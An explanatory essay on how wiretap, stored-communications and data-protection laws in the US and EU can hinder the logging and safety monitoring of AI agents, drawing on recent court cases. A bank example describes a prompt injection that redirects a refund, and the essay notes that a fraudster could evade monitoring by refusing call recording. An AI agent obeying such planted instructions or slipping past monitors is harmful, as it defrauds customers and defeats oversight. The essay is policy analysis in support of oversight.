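# How privacy, wiretap, data-retention, labour and device laws can obstruct the safety monitoring of AI systems

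## What safety monitoring records, and how an older law can stand in its way

Safety monitoring of an AI system means logging what the system does and reviewing the logs for misuse, where a person uses the system to cause harm, or misbehaviour, where the system does something its operator did not want. The companies that train AI models do this, as do many of the organisations that use them. Wiretap statutes, data protection rules, limits on watching employees and bans on breaking into other people's computers all affect this monitoring. Most of these laws are older than the AI systems, and legislators wrote them to protect people from surveillance and intrusion. They apply to AI monitoring because logs of an AI system's work usually also contain information about people.

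The overlap between what safety monitoring records and what older laws protect is widest for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a code editor. A chatbot's log holds a conversation with someone who chose to have it, but an agent's log can also hold the files it opened, the messages it sent and the replies of people who never dealt with an AI company. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) compares overseeing agents to the old economic problem that people who delegate work know less about it than those who do it. Monitoring is a standard remedy, but Kolt warns that it might not be effective for agents that act at unprecedented speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards agency NIST asked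 the public whether legal or privacy challenges stand in the way of monitoring the environments where agents run.

### The anatomy of a log

A log is the stored record of a system's prompts, outputs, reasoning text and tool actions. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software records, illustrates its format with a user who asks about the weather in Paris. The model calls a weather tool with "Paris" as the argument, and the tool returns "rainy, 57°F". A single field, the chat history that the model received as input, holds all of this, so a reviewer who wants to know why the model acted as it did reads both the user's question and the tool's result. This is harmless for a question about the weather, but other logs contain more sensitive information. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives emailing a colleague or making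 a financial transaction as an example of an agent's work, and there the argument of the tool call is the text of the email or the name of the payee.

A full log of an agent has six parts:

- the prompt, which is what the user or the surrounding software asked for
- the output, which is what the system answered
- the reasoning text, which the model writes for itself on the way to an answer or an action
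- the tool calls, with their arguments
- the data fetched, such as a web page, a file or a search result
- the identity of the user, with the account, the time and the size of the exchange.

Only the last of these is non-content data, meaning data about a communication rather than its contents. Many deployers keep little else. Anthropic's telemetry documentation for Cowork, its agent for office work, describes a default in which events carry only metadata, including an identifier that links each model call and tool action to the prompt that triggered it. An administrator has to switch on the recording of prompts and tool details. An older version of OpenTelemetry's open standard, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required such a switch in any tool able to record prompts, partly because users may type in personal information.

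A log can still identify the user when content is switched off, and the folder paths in it can name a client or an illness. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the export includes the user's email address, the paths of connected folders, and error messages whatever the setting, and the error messages sometimes repeat part of the request that caused them.

A thin log is also poor evidence. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) examines what a regulator or court could establish from a log that records only that an action occurred, when, and whether the system permitted it. Suppose a firm allows one agent to read confidential deal documents and another to message the trading desk. It would be an offence for information from the documents to reach the desk, but the log doesn't show whether it did. To show that, the log must also label the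 data by legal category and trace where it went. Janssen reaches this conclusion by logical construction, and a planned test with three panels of experts has no results yet. If the argument holds, privacy and oversight conflict here, because a log with those labels and traces reveals more about the people in it.

### Who reads the log, and when

Logging, safety monitoring and inspection are easily confused. Logging creates the record. Safety monitoring also includes reviewing that record, whether the system's operator does so or someone does so on the operator's behalf. Inspection is the examination of the system or its records by someone other than the operator. These terms are not settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, uses "monitoring" for any measurement of a system after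 release, including whether the service stays up. Safety monitoring here has a narrower meaning, closest to what the NIST report calls security monitoring.

A real-time check examines a single request or answer, usually with a classifier (a model trained to sort text into harmful and harmless), and can block it immediately. The operator need not keep anything afterwards. Review of stored logs covers days or weeks of activity across sessions and accounts, and can catch patterns that no single request would show. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze of OpenAI, in which someone asks in one conversation about the weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, also distinguishes real-time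 monitoring from activity logs, and adds agent identifiers, which let outsiders know that they are dealing with an agent and which one.

Real-time checks and stored logs raise different legal questions. A real-time check may resemble interception, which means acquiring a communication's content in a way that wiretap law restricts. Stored logs raise the question of the retention window, which is how long the operator keeps them before deleting them.

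Among those who read the records, the developer (the company that trains the model and usually runs it for others) has the widest view, because traffic from many customers passes through its servers and it can connect accounts that no single customer could. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which governs its most capable models, automated systems read conversations first. A small set of approved staff may open a conversation only through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do, so monitoring also creates records about the reviewers.

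The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work or products, sees only the activity in its own deployment, but in detail, including which employee asked for what. Outside evaluators and researchers usually see the least. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group, found that many companies let researchers test products for harmful uses but told them nothing about how people actually use the products. CDT wants researchers to have that information, but concedes that sharing chat logs raises serious privacy and trade-secrecy concerns. Regulators are the last to see the record, often after something has gone wrong, and they need it to support a finding.

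### A complaint at a German bank

Suppose an employee of a German bank asks an agent to settle a customer's complaint about a fee. The bank is the deployer. The agent runs on a US developer's model, so prompts and fetched data go to the developer's servers. The agent reads the customer's file, phones her at home in California, agrees a refund with her, and emails a colleague of the employee to ask him to pay it.

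| Record | What it holds | Whose information it is |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instruction, perhaps with the letter of complaint pasted in | The employee and the customer |
| User identity | The employee's account, email address and hours of work | The employee |
| Data fetched | The customer's file: balances, payments, notes of earlier calls | The customer, the people she pays or shares an account with, and the staff who wrote the notes |
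| Reasoning text | The agent's view of who is in the right | The customer, and the employee if the mistake was his |
| Phone call | Her number and both sides of the conversation | The customer, and anyone else who comes to the phone |
| Email | The address, the refund and the reason for it | The colleague, the customer and the employee |
| Output | A summary of the settlement | The customer and the employee |

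The bank also has an interest in nearly every row of the table, because the records contain details of its business and it must keep its customers' information confidential. Of the people listed, only the employee decided to use the agent, and he may have had little choice.

A reviewer could have good reason to want all of it. The letter of complaint might contain a hidden instruction to send the refund to a different account. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which a model follows text planted in data as if it were an instruction. The episode would look like an ordinary refund in the metadata. To find the attack, someone would have to read the customer's letter alongside the reasoning text and the colleague's email.

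### Five ways a law can obstruct

A law can obstruct monitoring by forbidding it, requiring someone's consent or agreement, or exposing whoever does it to damages. It can also be so unclear that firms hold back from monitoring, or lead customers to demand contracts that rule it out.

Outright prohibition is the rarest of these obstacles. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research centre, argued in its answer to NIST's question that privacy and communications laws seldom ban monitoring as such. These laws do ban excessive monitoring. France's data protection authority fined the warehouse company Amazon France Logistique €32 million for monitoring its employees more closely than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, allows. In December 2025 France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million, finding that the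 authority had erred on certain productivity indicators, and rejected the rest of Amazon's challenge. The case did not involve an AI agent, but the test was whether the monitoring was proportionate, and an employer who logs an agent minute by minute may have to meet the same test for the employee using it.

Consent requirements can obstruct both the collection and the inspection of monitoring records. Under Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, anyone who stores or accesses information on a user's device needs the user's consent, unless a narrow exemption applies. A tool that records what the agent does on the bank employee's laptop might fall under this rule, and ICLE considers it unresolved whether such a tool counts as "strictly necessary". Rao and colleagues quote an analysis by Pratt and Tanjaya, which says that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally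 share without consent. In some countries, the agreement must come from a representative body instead of the person concerned. In Germany, for example, this can be the works council, which a firm's employees elect to represent them.

Damages are a real risk in California. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to customer-service lines alleged that Google's AI software had intercepted and analysed their calls in breach of the state's wiretap statute. In February 2025 a federal court refused to dismiss the claims, which allows the case to proceed but is not a finding that Google broke the law. *Wiretap Suits Pit Old Privacy Laws Against New AI Technology* (Dissent, 2025) reposts a report by Christopher Brown on a growing stream of such suits over AI tools from Google, Invoca and ConverseNow. The software in these cases assists or replaces call-centre staff and is not used for safety, but a safety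 monitor that listened to the bank's call with its Californian customer would acquire the same kind of content.

ICLE considers lack of legal clarity the central obstacle. Monitoring too much is a discrete violation that someone can take to court, whereas the losses from monitoring too little are diffuse and hard to trace to any decision. A firm that cannot tell how much monitoring the law allows therefore does better to record less. US enforcement pushes firms in both directions. The Federal Trade Commission has acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for running AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, and it has ordered the alcohol-delivery company Drizly to delete data that no longer served a legitimate business purpose. *Do AI Agents Have Rights?*, in CPO Magazine, gives an example of a firm holding back. Its author overheard someone say that their company could not monitor what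 its developers did in their coding consoles because of the GDPR, and suspected an overcorrection.

The incentive ICLE describes is plausible, but there is little evidence of how large it is. The overheard remark is anecdotal, and ICLE argues largely by analogy. For instance, it cites a finding by Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen that high uncertainty roughly halves firms' first-year investment response to a change in demand. Neither the remark nor the analogies measure how much logging of AI agents firms have chosen not to do.

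Even when a law leaves an AI developer free to monitor, its customers' legal duties can lead them to restrict monitoring by contract. A bank or hospital with secrecy duties may insist on zero data retention, meaning that the developer does not keep the customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. AdExchanger's *AI Is Moving Fast. The Law, Not So Much* reports a complaint from Mengyi Xu, a lawyer at Anthropic, that the EU AI Act expects model makers to watch how their systems behave in the world while many large customers refuse to let them see any traffic. Cohere, another developer, lets customers embed its models in their own environments and does not see how they use them. Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models in June 2026, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes its later retreat to pushback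 from business customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a more limited change, a temporary option for eligible customers, and mentions organisations whose "privacy or regulatory obligations" make retention by Anthropic difficult. Some customers surely have no such obligation and only want to protect their trade secrets, so not every contract of this kind results from a law.

### What "unintentionally" means

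A law obstructs safety monitoring unintentionally when legislators wrote it to govern the surveillance of people and did not consider AI systems. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act, passed in 1986, is a clear case. Its central distinction is between messages in transit and messages in storage. ICLE points out that this distinction suits discrete messages but fits badly with an agent's continuous, copied data flows, where the arguments of one tool call might be "content" under one provision and system data under another. The AI Act, by contrast, was written with AI systems in mind and expressly makes its duty to keep logs subject to data protection law, so any obstruction that results from that clause is not unintentional in this sense.

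The word describes only the lawmakers' state of mind, not whether the rule does any good. The customer in California has the same privacy interest in her phone call whether a detective listens to it or a safety classifier processes it. Monitoring can also create new dangers. ICLE cites research in which attackers extracted private information at much higher rates through filters and output monitors than through the model itself.

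ICLE proposes a way to separate real protection from friction. It counts a restriction as friction if the records it blocks, such as error codes or the metadata of tool calls, serve mainly to detect breaches, are less intrusive than captured content, and reveal little about anyone. This test works for much of ordinary computer security, but it does not resolve the case of the bank's hidden instruction, because the evidence there is content.

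### Laws that require records

Other laws support record-keeping. The GDPR itself obliges firms to secure the personal data they hold, which is hard to do without some logging, and US health privacy rules require audit logs. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, uses the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 as a model. The Act made US banks keep records of their customers' identities and transactions and report large transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, in part because the government still needed legal process to see the records. De Mello Barreto thinks a similar duty could cover the most dangerous uses of AI, though courts might ask for stronger safeguards because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a bank.

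A duty only to report is weaker and can discourage companies from monitoring. US providers must report child sexual abuse material that they detect but need not search for it, and de Mello Barreto notes that some companies may choose not to look under such a rule. A duty to keep records can leave gaps in what firms monitor. ICLE expects firms to spend their monitoring budgets on the logs that statutes require, and to leave reasoning text and patterns across sessions unrecorded, because no statute requires them and several make them risky to collect.

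## Wiretap law: when does a monitor intercept a communication?

Wiretap law applies when someone acquires the content of a message. The main US statute is the Wiretap Act, which Congress passed in 1968 for telephone calls and extended to electronic messages in 1986. California has its own, stricter law, and EU countries must protect the confidentiality of communications under the ePrivacy Directive. All three depend heavily on who took part in the conversation and who agreed to the interception.

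### The federal rule and its exceptions

The Act's central section, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* in the US Code (2023), makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a communication or procure someone else to do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and victims can also sue. Under the US Code's *Definitions*, to intercept means to use a device to acquire the contents of a communication, that is, information about its substance or meaning. The communication can be spoken, "wire" (carrying a human voice over a network) or "electronic" (almost any other transfer of text, images or data). Courts also require that the acquisition happen during transmission, as the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002).

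A classifier that reads prompts as they arrive seems to meet every part of this definition. Opening a stored log a week later is not interception, although creating the log may have been. Metadata is outside the definition. "Contents" once included the identity of the parties and the existence of the communication, but Congress deleted those words in 1986. The Act also lets a provider record the fact that a communication began or ended, to protect itself or its users from fraud and abuse. This is the closest the statute comes to a rule for safety monitoring, but such a record would not reveal the hidden instruction in the German bank's letter of complaint.

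A monitor needs an exception to read content lawfully. A party to a communication may intercept it, and so may anyone who has the prior consent of one party. Neither exception applies if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). Courts disagree about how much a plaintiff must allege to invoke this limit. Duane Morris' *Massachusetts Federal Court Dismisses Adtech ECPA Class Action* (2026) describes a suit over Meta's tracking code in which the plaintiffs relied on alleged breaches of health privacy law. The judge dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs alleged nothing to suggest that the defendants' purpose was to commit those breaches. On that reading, the limit is unlikely to apply to a monitor meant to prevent crime.

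Providers of communication services have two further exceptions. Equipment that a provider uses in the ordinary course of its business does not count as an intercepting device, so acquiring content with it is not interception. The provider's staff may also intercept messages when this is a necessary incident to running the service or to protecting the provider's "rights or property". Under this second exception, a company that offers a wire (voice) communication service to the public may listen at random only for mechanical or quality checks. Text chats are not wire communications, so this limit does not apply to random sampling of them.

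It is uncertain whether a chatbot's developer counts as such a provider. The statute defines an electronic communication service as one that gives its users the ability to send or receive communications. Read literally, this includes chatbots, but it also includes nearly every website. In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), a federal court in California refused to treat Amazon as a provider merely because customers sent it messages through its site. An agent that sends emails and places calls for its user fits the definition better. A developer might not welcome the status, since public providers also face limits on disclosing the communications they carry, including by sharing logs with others.

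### California's all-party rule

Loring, Ramsden and Lee (2026) write in *The Chatbot on the Witness Stand* that California legislators were thinking of someone physically tapping a landline when they passed the Invasion of Privacy Act in 1967. Section 631 of the act forbids tapping a line, reading a message in transit without the consent of all parties, using what one learns in this way, and helping anyone else do these things. Section 632 forbids eavesdropping on or recording a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. A communication is confidential if a party to it could reasonably expect that nobody was overhearing or recording it.

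The federal Act would let a bank consent to the monitoring of its own calls. In California the customer must also consent, and she can sue without showing any loss. According to Privacy World's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025), she can claim $5,000 per violation or three times her actual damages, whichever is greater. An operator whose monitor unlawfully processed 10,000 calls would therefore owe $50 million on paper, which makes class actions attractive.

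Consent can be implied. *AI Transcription Tools* (Charfoos, Reed and Chaskes, 2026) cites *Rojas v. HSBC* (2023), in which a California appeal court rejected a claim because the plaintiff had implicitly consented to the recording of calls. But according to Loring and colleagues, courts give little weight to implied consent if the business did not disclose that a particular outside vendor was involved and what it could do with the conversation. A recorded announcement can therefore establish consent, but the familiar one that a call "may be recorded" is perhaps not enough.

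### The EU rule

Article 5(1) of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, tapping, storing or otherwise intercepting communications, unless the users concerned consent or a national law authorises it. The article protects traffic data, such as who contacted whom and when, as well as content, so a metadata log that raises no problem under the US Act can still breach it. It permits the technical storage needed to deliver a message, but has no equivalent of the American exceptions for a provider's ordinary business or property. The EU therefore passed a temporary derogation so that messaging services could scan for child-abuse material.

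All this applies only to public networks and publicly available communications services. Since December 2020, the European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive, has defined those services. Its definition covers internet access, services that mainly carry signals, and "interpersonal communications services", through which a finite number of people exchange information with recipients they have chosen. Email and messaging apps are in the last group. A chatbot fits this last group poorly because the user is writing to a machine, and the Code's recitals exclude websites and exchanges between machines. But the recitals include communication with a company if a human is on at least one side. Even if a court applied that to a chatbot, the developer could argue that it was the recipient of the message and not an eavesdropper.

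A stand-alone chatbot is thus probably outside Article 5(1). But an agent's emails and phone calls travel over services that the directive plainly covers, regardless of how the agent itself is classified. An outside monitor that listened to the German bank's agent on the telephone would need consent from both ends of the call, or a law that allowed the monitoring. It is less clear whether the rule still applies when the bank copies an email at its own end after it has arrived.

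### Tape recorder or eavesdropper?

Most Californian wiretap disputes over AI concern a vendor whose software handles another company's calls or chats. A party to a conversation cannot be liable under section 631 for eavesdropping on it, so the vendor argues that it is only the company's tool. Courts start from two old telephone cases. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man who had taped his own call was not liable. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had someone listen in on a call with her former husband. The California Supreme Court held that the former husband had a claim against the listener, whom it called an "unannounced second auditor", and added that the auditor could be a machine.

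Under the extension test, a vendor that captures and stores data only for its client is like the tape recorder in *Rogers*. The leading case is *Graham v. Noom* (2021), about software that replayed visitors' clicks and keystrokes for a website's owner. Under the capability test, a vendor is a third party if it can use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does. This test draws on the reasoning in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), where the court noted that section 631 lists reading a message and using it as separate wrongs. If plaintiffs had to prove use to prove reading, the ban on use would be redundant. The judge also noted that the court in *Ribas* did not consider what the listener intended to do with the information.

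*Ambriz v. Google, LLC* concerned Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, which can talk to callers itself or assist a human operator. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a complaint about a call to Verizon with permission to amend, then let the amended complaint proceed in February 2025. According to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025), the court held that the complaint adequately alleged that Google learned what callers said no later than its business customer did, and therefore while the words were in transit. Google answered that its contracts barred it from using the data without the customer's permission, and that it had not trained its model on any of it. Loring and colleagues report that the alleged capability to use the data was enough, though the court did not decide whether Google had that capability.

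The same court explained its reasoning more fully in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025). Eliza Taylor telephoned a Domino's in California to order a pizza and gave her name, address and card number. The automated voice that thanked her for calling Domino's belonged to ConverseNow, whose assistants take millions of restaurant calls a month. ConverseNow's website and privacy policy described using calls to improve its products. In August 2025 Judge Susan Illston adopted the capability test and let the claims under both sections proceed. ConverseNow had argued that it was a party to the calls because callers were talking to its assistant. The judge rejected this because the callers believed they were talking to Domino's. She also rejected the defence that nobody has a privacy interest in pizza toppings, since the call included payment details. Whether Taylor's expectation of confidentiality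 was reasonable remains a question of fact.

Federal judges elsewhere in California have also applied the capability test. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, report that a San Diego court did so in November 2025 in a case against Invoca, whose software turns customer calls into searchable transcripts. But these rulings were all on motions to dismiss, where a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Defendants have done better once courts had evidence to consider. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, as Loring and colleagues describe it, the Ninth Circuit upheld judgment for a shoe company because technical capability without proof of an actual interception did not establish a violation. The defendants also won summary judgment in *Torres v. Prudential Financial, Inc* (2025), a US District Court case about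 software that recorded visitors as they filled in a web form.

### Lisota and Otter.ai

The same kind of product led to a different result under federal law. Megan Lisota phoned her dental clinic, which used a RingCentral telephone system that transcribed, summarised and analysed calls with AI. She sued RingCentral and Heartland Dental, the company that had arranged the system, under the federal Act alone. In January 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* that secret listening was a real enough injury for her to sue over, but dismissed the claim under the ordinary-course exception.

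Courts read that exception in two ways. Some accept anything that serves the provider's legitimate business purposes. Others require the interception to be connected to the provider's ability to deliver its service. Judge Lindsay Jenkins did not choose between these readings, because she thought RingCentral satisfied even the narrower one. It sold an "AI-powered" communications platform, and it could not provide live transcripts without listening live. Training its algorithms on the calls was at least "incidental" to the service. She distinguished earlier cases in which Google and Facebook had allegedly scanned messages to target advertising, since advertising pays for a service without being part of it.

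Lisota filed an amended complaint, which argued that the AI features were optional extras, according to lawsnap's *Is Your AI Phone System Wiretapping Your Customers?* *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*, in Becker's, reports that the judge dismissed the amended complaint in July 2026, this time with prejudice, which means Lisota cannot file it again. In January the judge had left open whether a vendor like RingCentral is itself a party to the call. She also did not have to decide who qualifies as a communication service, because Lisota accepted that RingCentral did, a concession that a model developer could not count on.

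By contrast, the Otter.ai ruling of August 2026 let both the federal and the Californian claims proceed. Otter's assistant joins video meetings, records them and produces transcripts. The complaint, described in ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), alleges that Otter also builds voiceprints and trains its models on the recordings, and that its privacy policy leaves account holders to obtain everyone else's consent. Otter replied that it only acts for the host of the meeting. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the court found it plausible that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, and so could be a third-party eavesdropper.

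The account holder's consent would normally satisfy the federal Act. MoFo's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* explains that the plaintiffs rely on a limit to this rule, under which consent does not excuse an interception made for a criminal or tortious purpose. Judge Eumi Lee let the federal wiretap claim proceed but dismissed the computer-hacking claims with permission to amend, as MLex reported in *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Several plaintiffs also failed to plead a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's, in *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). No one has yet proved what Otter did with the recordings or whether participants knew about them.

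### The claims against ChatGPT and Grok

Users have also brought wiretap claims against chatbot developers, but so far mostly over advertising technology. In May 2026 Saje Lim sued OpenAI in northern California. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) called the suit one of the first federal cases of its kind. *Couture v. OpenAI* followed about a week later, and its *Class Action Complaint* (2026) relies on the federal Act and on sections 631 and 632. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google*, the theory is that tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent users' queries to Meta and Google in real time. In a similar suit against xAI, a user named Skaggs alleges that Grok's website passed the web addresses of conversations to Google, Meta and TikTok (Top Class Actions, 2026).

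In August 2026 the claims were still at an early stage. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that the plaintiff had agreed to its terms of use and privacy policy. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, looked to the Otter ruling for clues about how courts would treat ChatGPT and Grok.

Another suit against OpenAI is more relevant to safety monitoring. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users allege that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent and that OpenAI misled users about their privacy. Developers also use human reviewers to check for misuse, so a ruling on who may read chats, and what notice users must receive, could affect safety teams whatever the purpose of the reviews in this case.

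### What carries over to safety monitoring

None of the four main rulings concerns a safety monitor. In those cases the plaintiffs complain that a vendor profits from their words, and a judge may well be more sympathetic to a company looking for fraud or a planned attack. But a good purpose is no defence under California's capability test. The test depends on what a vendor could do with a conversation, and a safety firm that stores transcripts could usually train a product on them. Section 631 also forbids using intercepted information "for any purpose".

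Purpose matters more under the federal ordinary-course exception, and *Lisota* helps monitors there. If training an algorithm on customers' calls is incidental to a telephone service, then checking for abuse seems at least as closely connected to an AI service. The judge also relied largely on RingCentral's marketing to characterize its business, so a developer that openly sells a monitored service may be in a stronger position than one that monitors quietly. A plaintiff would reply that the model could answer questions without the check, and a court that applied the narrower reading strictly might agree.

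The easiest case is a developer's classifier that reads the chats of the developer's own users. These users are exchanging messages with the developer's system, so the developer has a good argument that it is a party to the conversation under both federal and California law. In a case against Papa John's, the Ninth Circuit confirmed that a party cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation. The argument weakens when the same model runs another company's product. Someone using a bank's chatbot thinks they are talking to the bank, so the developer looks much like Google in *Ambriz* or ConverseNow in *Taylor*, even if the classifier is identical.

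Suppose next that the bank hires an outside firm to watch its agent in real time. Under the federal Act, the bank's consent should be enough for conversations in which the bank takes part. In California, the firm's position depends on what its system allows it to do with the data. A contract that forbids the firm to reuse the data may not get a case dismissed, as Google found. A technical barrier might, such as running the monitor on the bank's own servers, from which the firm cannot retrieve the transcripts. In *Williams v. What If Holdings* (2022), which the *Taylor* order discusses, a vendor escaped liability because nobody alleged that it did anything with the data except store it. But such a barrier would make the monitoring less effective, because the firm could not use the logs of an attack on one bank to recognise the same attack on another.

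Waiting until the conversation is over would also help, since both the federal Act and the relevant part of section 631 concern messages in transit. But the monitor could then no longer stop the refund from going to the wrong account. Section 632 would still be a problem, because someone has to record the call before anybody can review it.

The call to the bank's customer at home is the hardest of these cases. She has accepted no terms from the bank's AI developer or its monitor, and a conversation about her account is very likely confidential. Section 632 requires everyone's consent to a recording, so it is not enough that the bank was a party to the call. Being abroad may not protect the bank either. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the state's rule to a brokerage that recorded calls with Californian clients from Georgia, though a German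 caller would raise further questions of jurisdiction. The practical solution is for the agent to say at the start that it is an AI, that the call is recorded and that named companies analyse it. Farley and Saladrigas doubt that a standard recording notice covers live analysis by an unannounced third party. If the customer objects, the agent has to end the call or continue without a monitor, so a fraudster who wanted to manipulate the agent would have good reason to object.

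The application of wiretap law to messages between two agents is almost untested. The federal definition of an electronic communication covers data "of any nature" and does not require a human author. But a party must be able to consent, and an agent is not a legal person, so the parties are presumably the people or organisations that run the agents. If the bank runs both agents, it can consent for both. If a payment company runs one of them, the bank's consent is enough under the federal Act, but in California the payment company would have to consent too, which the two firms could arrange by contract. The customer whose refund the messages concern would not need to consent, because wiretap law protects the parties to a message and not the people it mentions, so she would have to rely on data protection law.

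### Do the existing exceptions leave enough room?

De Mello Barreto thinks US law generally leaves companies enough flexibility to monitor their services when necessary. He cites the federal exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business, the provider's rights and property, and emergency disclosures. This seems right for the situation he has in mind, where a developer monitors its own chatbot for misuse. None of the rulings above suggests that such a developer is intercepting anything.

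Consent is the weakest of these supports. He partly concedes this, noting that lawyers often question whether a privacy policy is enough. Much depends on the design of the sign-up screen. A judge kept a privacy suit against xAI in California because Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That decision concerned a clause about where users may sue, but xAI would have to obtain any consent to monitoring through the same screens. Meta, by contrast, defeated a claim about voiceprints because the plaintiff had agreed to its use of his data when he opened his account, as Law360 reports in *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. A developer can fix a bad screen, so it can manage this problem where its own users are concerned.

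A more basic limit of the exception for rights and property is that it protects the provider, while the gravest harms that safety monitoring aims to prevent, such as an attack with a biological weapon, would fall on third parties. A developer could argue, often truthfully, that monitoring protects it from liability and its servers from abuse, but this argument fits least well when the monitoring is done purely for the public's sake.

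De Mello Barreto's argument also rests on the federal Act, but the main difficulties are in California. The legislature there considered a broad exception for commercial purposes in SB 690, a bill that Loring and colleagues described as stalled in April 2026. The version that later passed is much narrower. According to Duane Morris' *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690*, it restricts private suits over online tracking under section 638.51, a separate provision on devices that record metadata. It would not help an outside firm that monitors an agent's conversations, or a bank whose agent telephones someone in California, because their legal risk comes from sections 631 and 632.

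## Stored communications law: to whom may an AI company show its logs?

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, restricts whom a developer may show its stored logs to. It also sets out how the authorities can force a company to hand them over. The Act does not stop a developer from reviewing those logs for its own monitoring, because a provider may read what is on its own servers.

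### What the ban covers

Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, describe the two kinds of provider that the Act covers. An electronic communication service, a term the Wiretap Act also uses, is a provider such as an email company. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public, as a cloud storage company does. The distinction made more sense in 1986, when people downloaded their email and the provider soon deleted its copy, than it does now that many companies provide both services.

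Section 2702 forbids either kind of provider, if it serves the public, from knowingly disclosing the content of a user's communications to anyone. For non-content data, such as names, card numbers and login times, it forbids disclosure only to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a federal, state or local agency in the United States. Private companies and foreign governments fall outside that definition.

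| Recipient | Prompts and outputs | Account details and metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator or rival company | Forbidden without an exception | Allowed |
| US agency, including the police | Forbidden without an exception or a legal order | Forbidden without an exception or a legal order |
| Foreign government | Forbidden without an exception | Allowed |

Under this Act, a developer may give a suspicious user's name and login times to a competitor but not to the FBI. Removing the names from a transcript does not make it legal to share, because the Act protects the substance of a message even if the reader can't tell who wrote it. The ban does not apply to a company that runs an agent only for its own staff, since it offers no service to the public. As far as this Act is concerned, the German bank could therefore show its own logs to anyone, but the American developer that hosts the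 model could not.

### The exceptions

Pell and Salgado consider the Act's list of exceptions exhaustive because Congress included even cases that might seem obvious, such as delivering a message to its addressee. The exceptions permit disclosure but do not require it.

The sender or recipient of a message can consent to its disclosure, and so can the subscriber of a remote computing service. This works well for business customers: if a hidden instruction hijacks a bank's AI agent, the bank can let the developer show the log to anyone who might help. A consumer who is planning a crime will not agree, so the developer would have to find consent in its terms of service. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), a federal court in New York refused to let a copyright owner see videos that users had marked as private, and rejected the argument that the users had consented by accepting YouTube's terms. In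 *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018, summarised by Justia), the California Supreme Court did find consent, but for posts that users had made public.

A provider may also disclose content when doing so is necessarily incident to running its service or protecting its own rights or property. This exception probably covers disclosure to a contractor who reviews flagged chats for the developer. Like the similar exception in the Wiretap Act, it is poorly suited to cases where the danger is to third parties.

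The emergency exception is the most important one for severe harm. A provider may give content or account records to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. When Congress introduced this exception in 2001, the danger had to be "immediate" and the provider's belief had to be reasonable. A year later, Congress changed the rule for content, deleting "immediate" and requiring only a good-faith belief. A provider that holds this belief therefore doesn't break the law if it turns out to be wrong.

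Providers must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private clearing house that passes the reports to the police, and section 2702 lets providers include the content. The Act has no comparable channel for reporting weapons or planned attacks.

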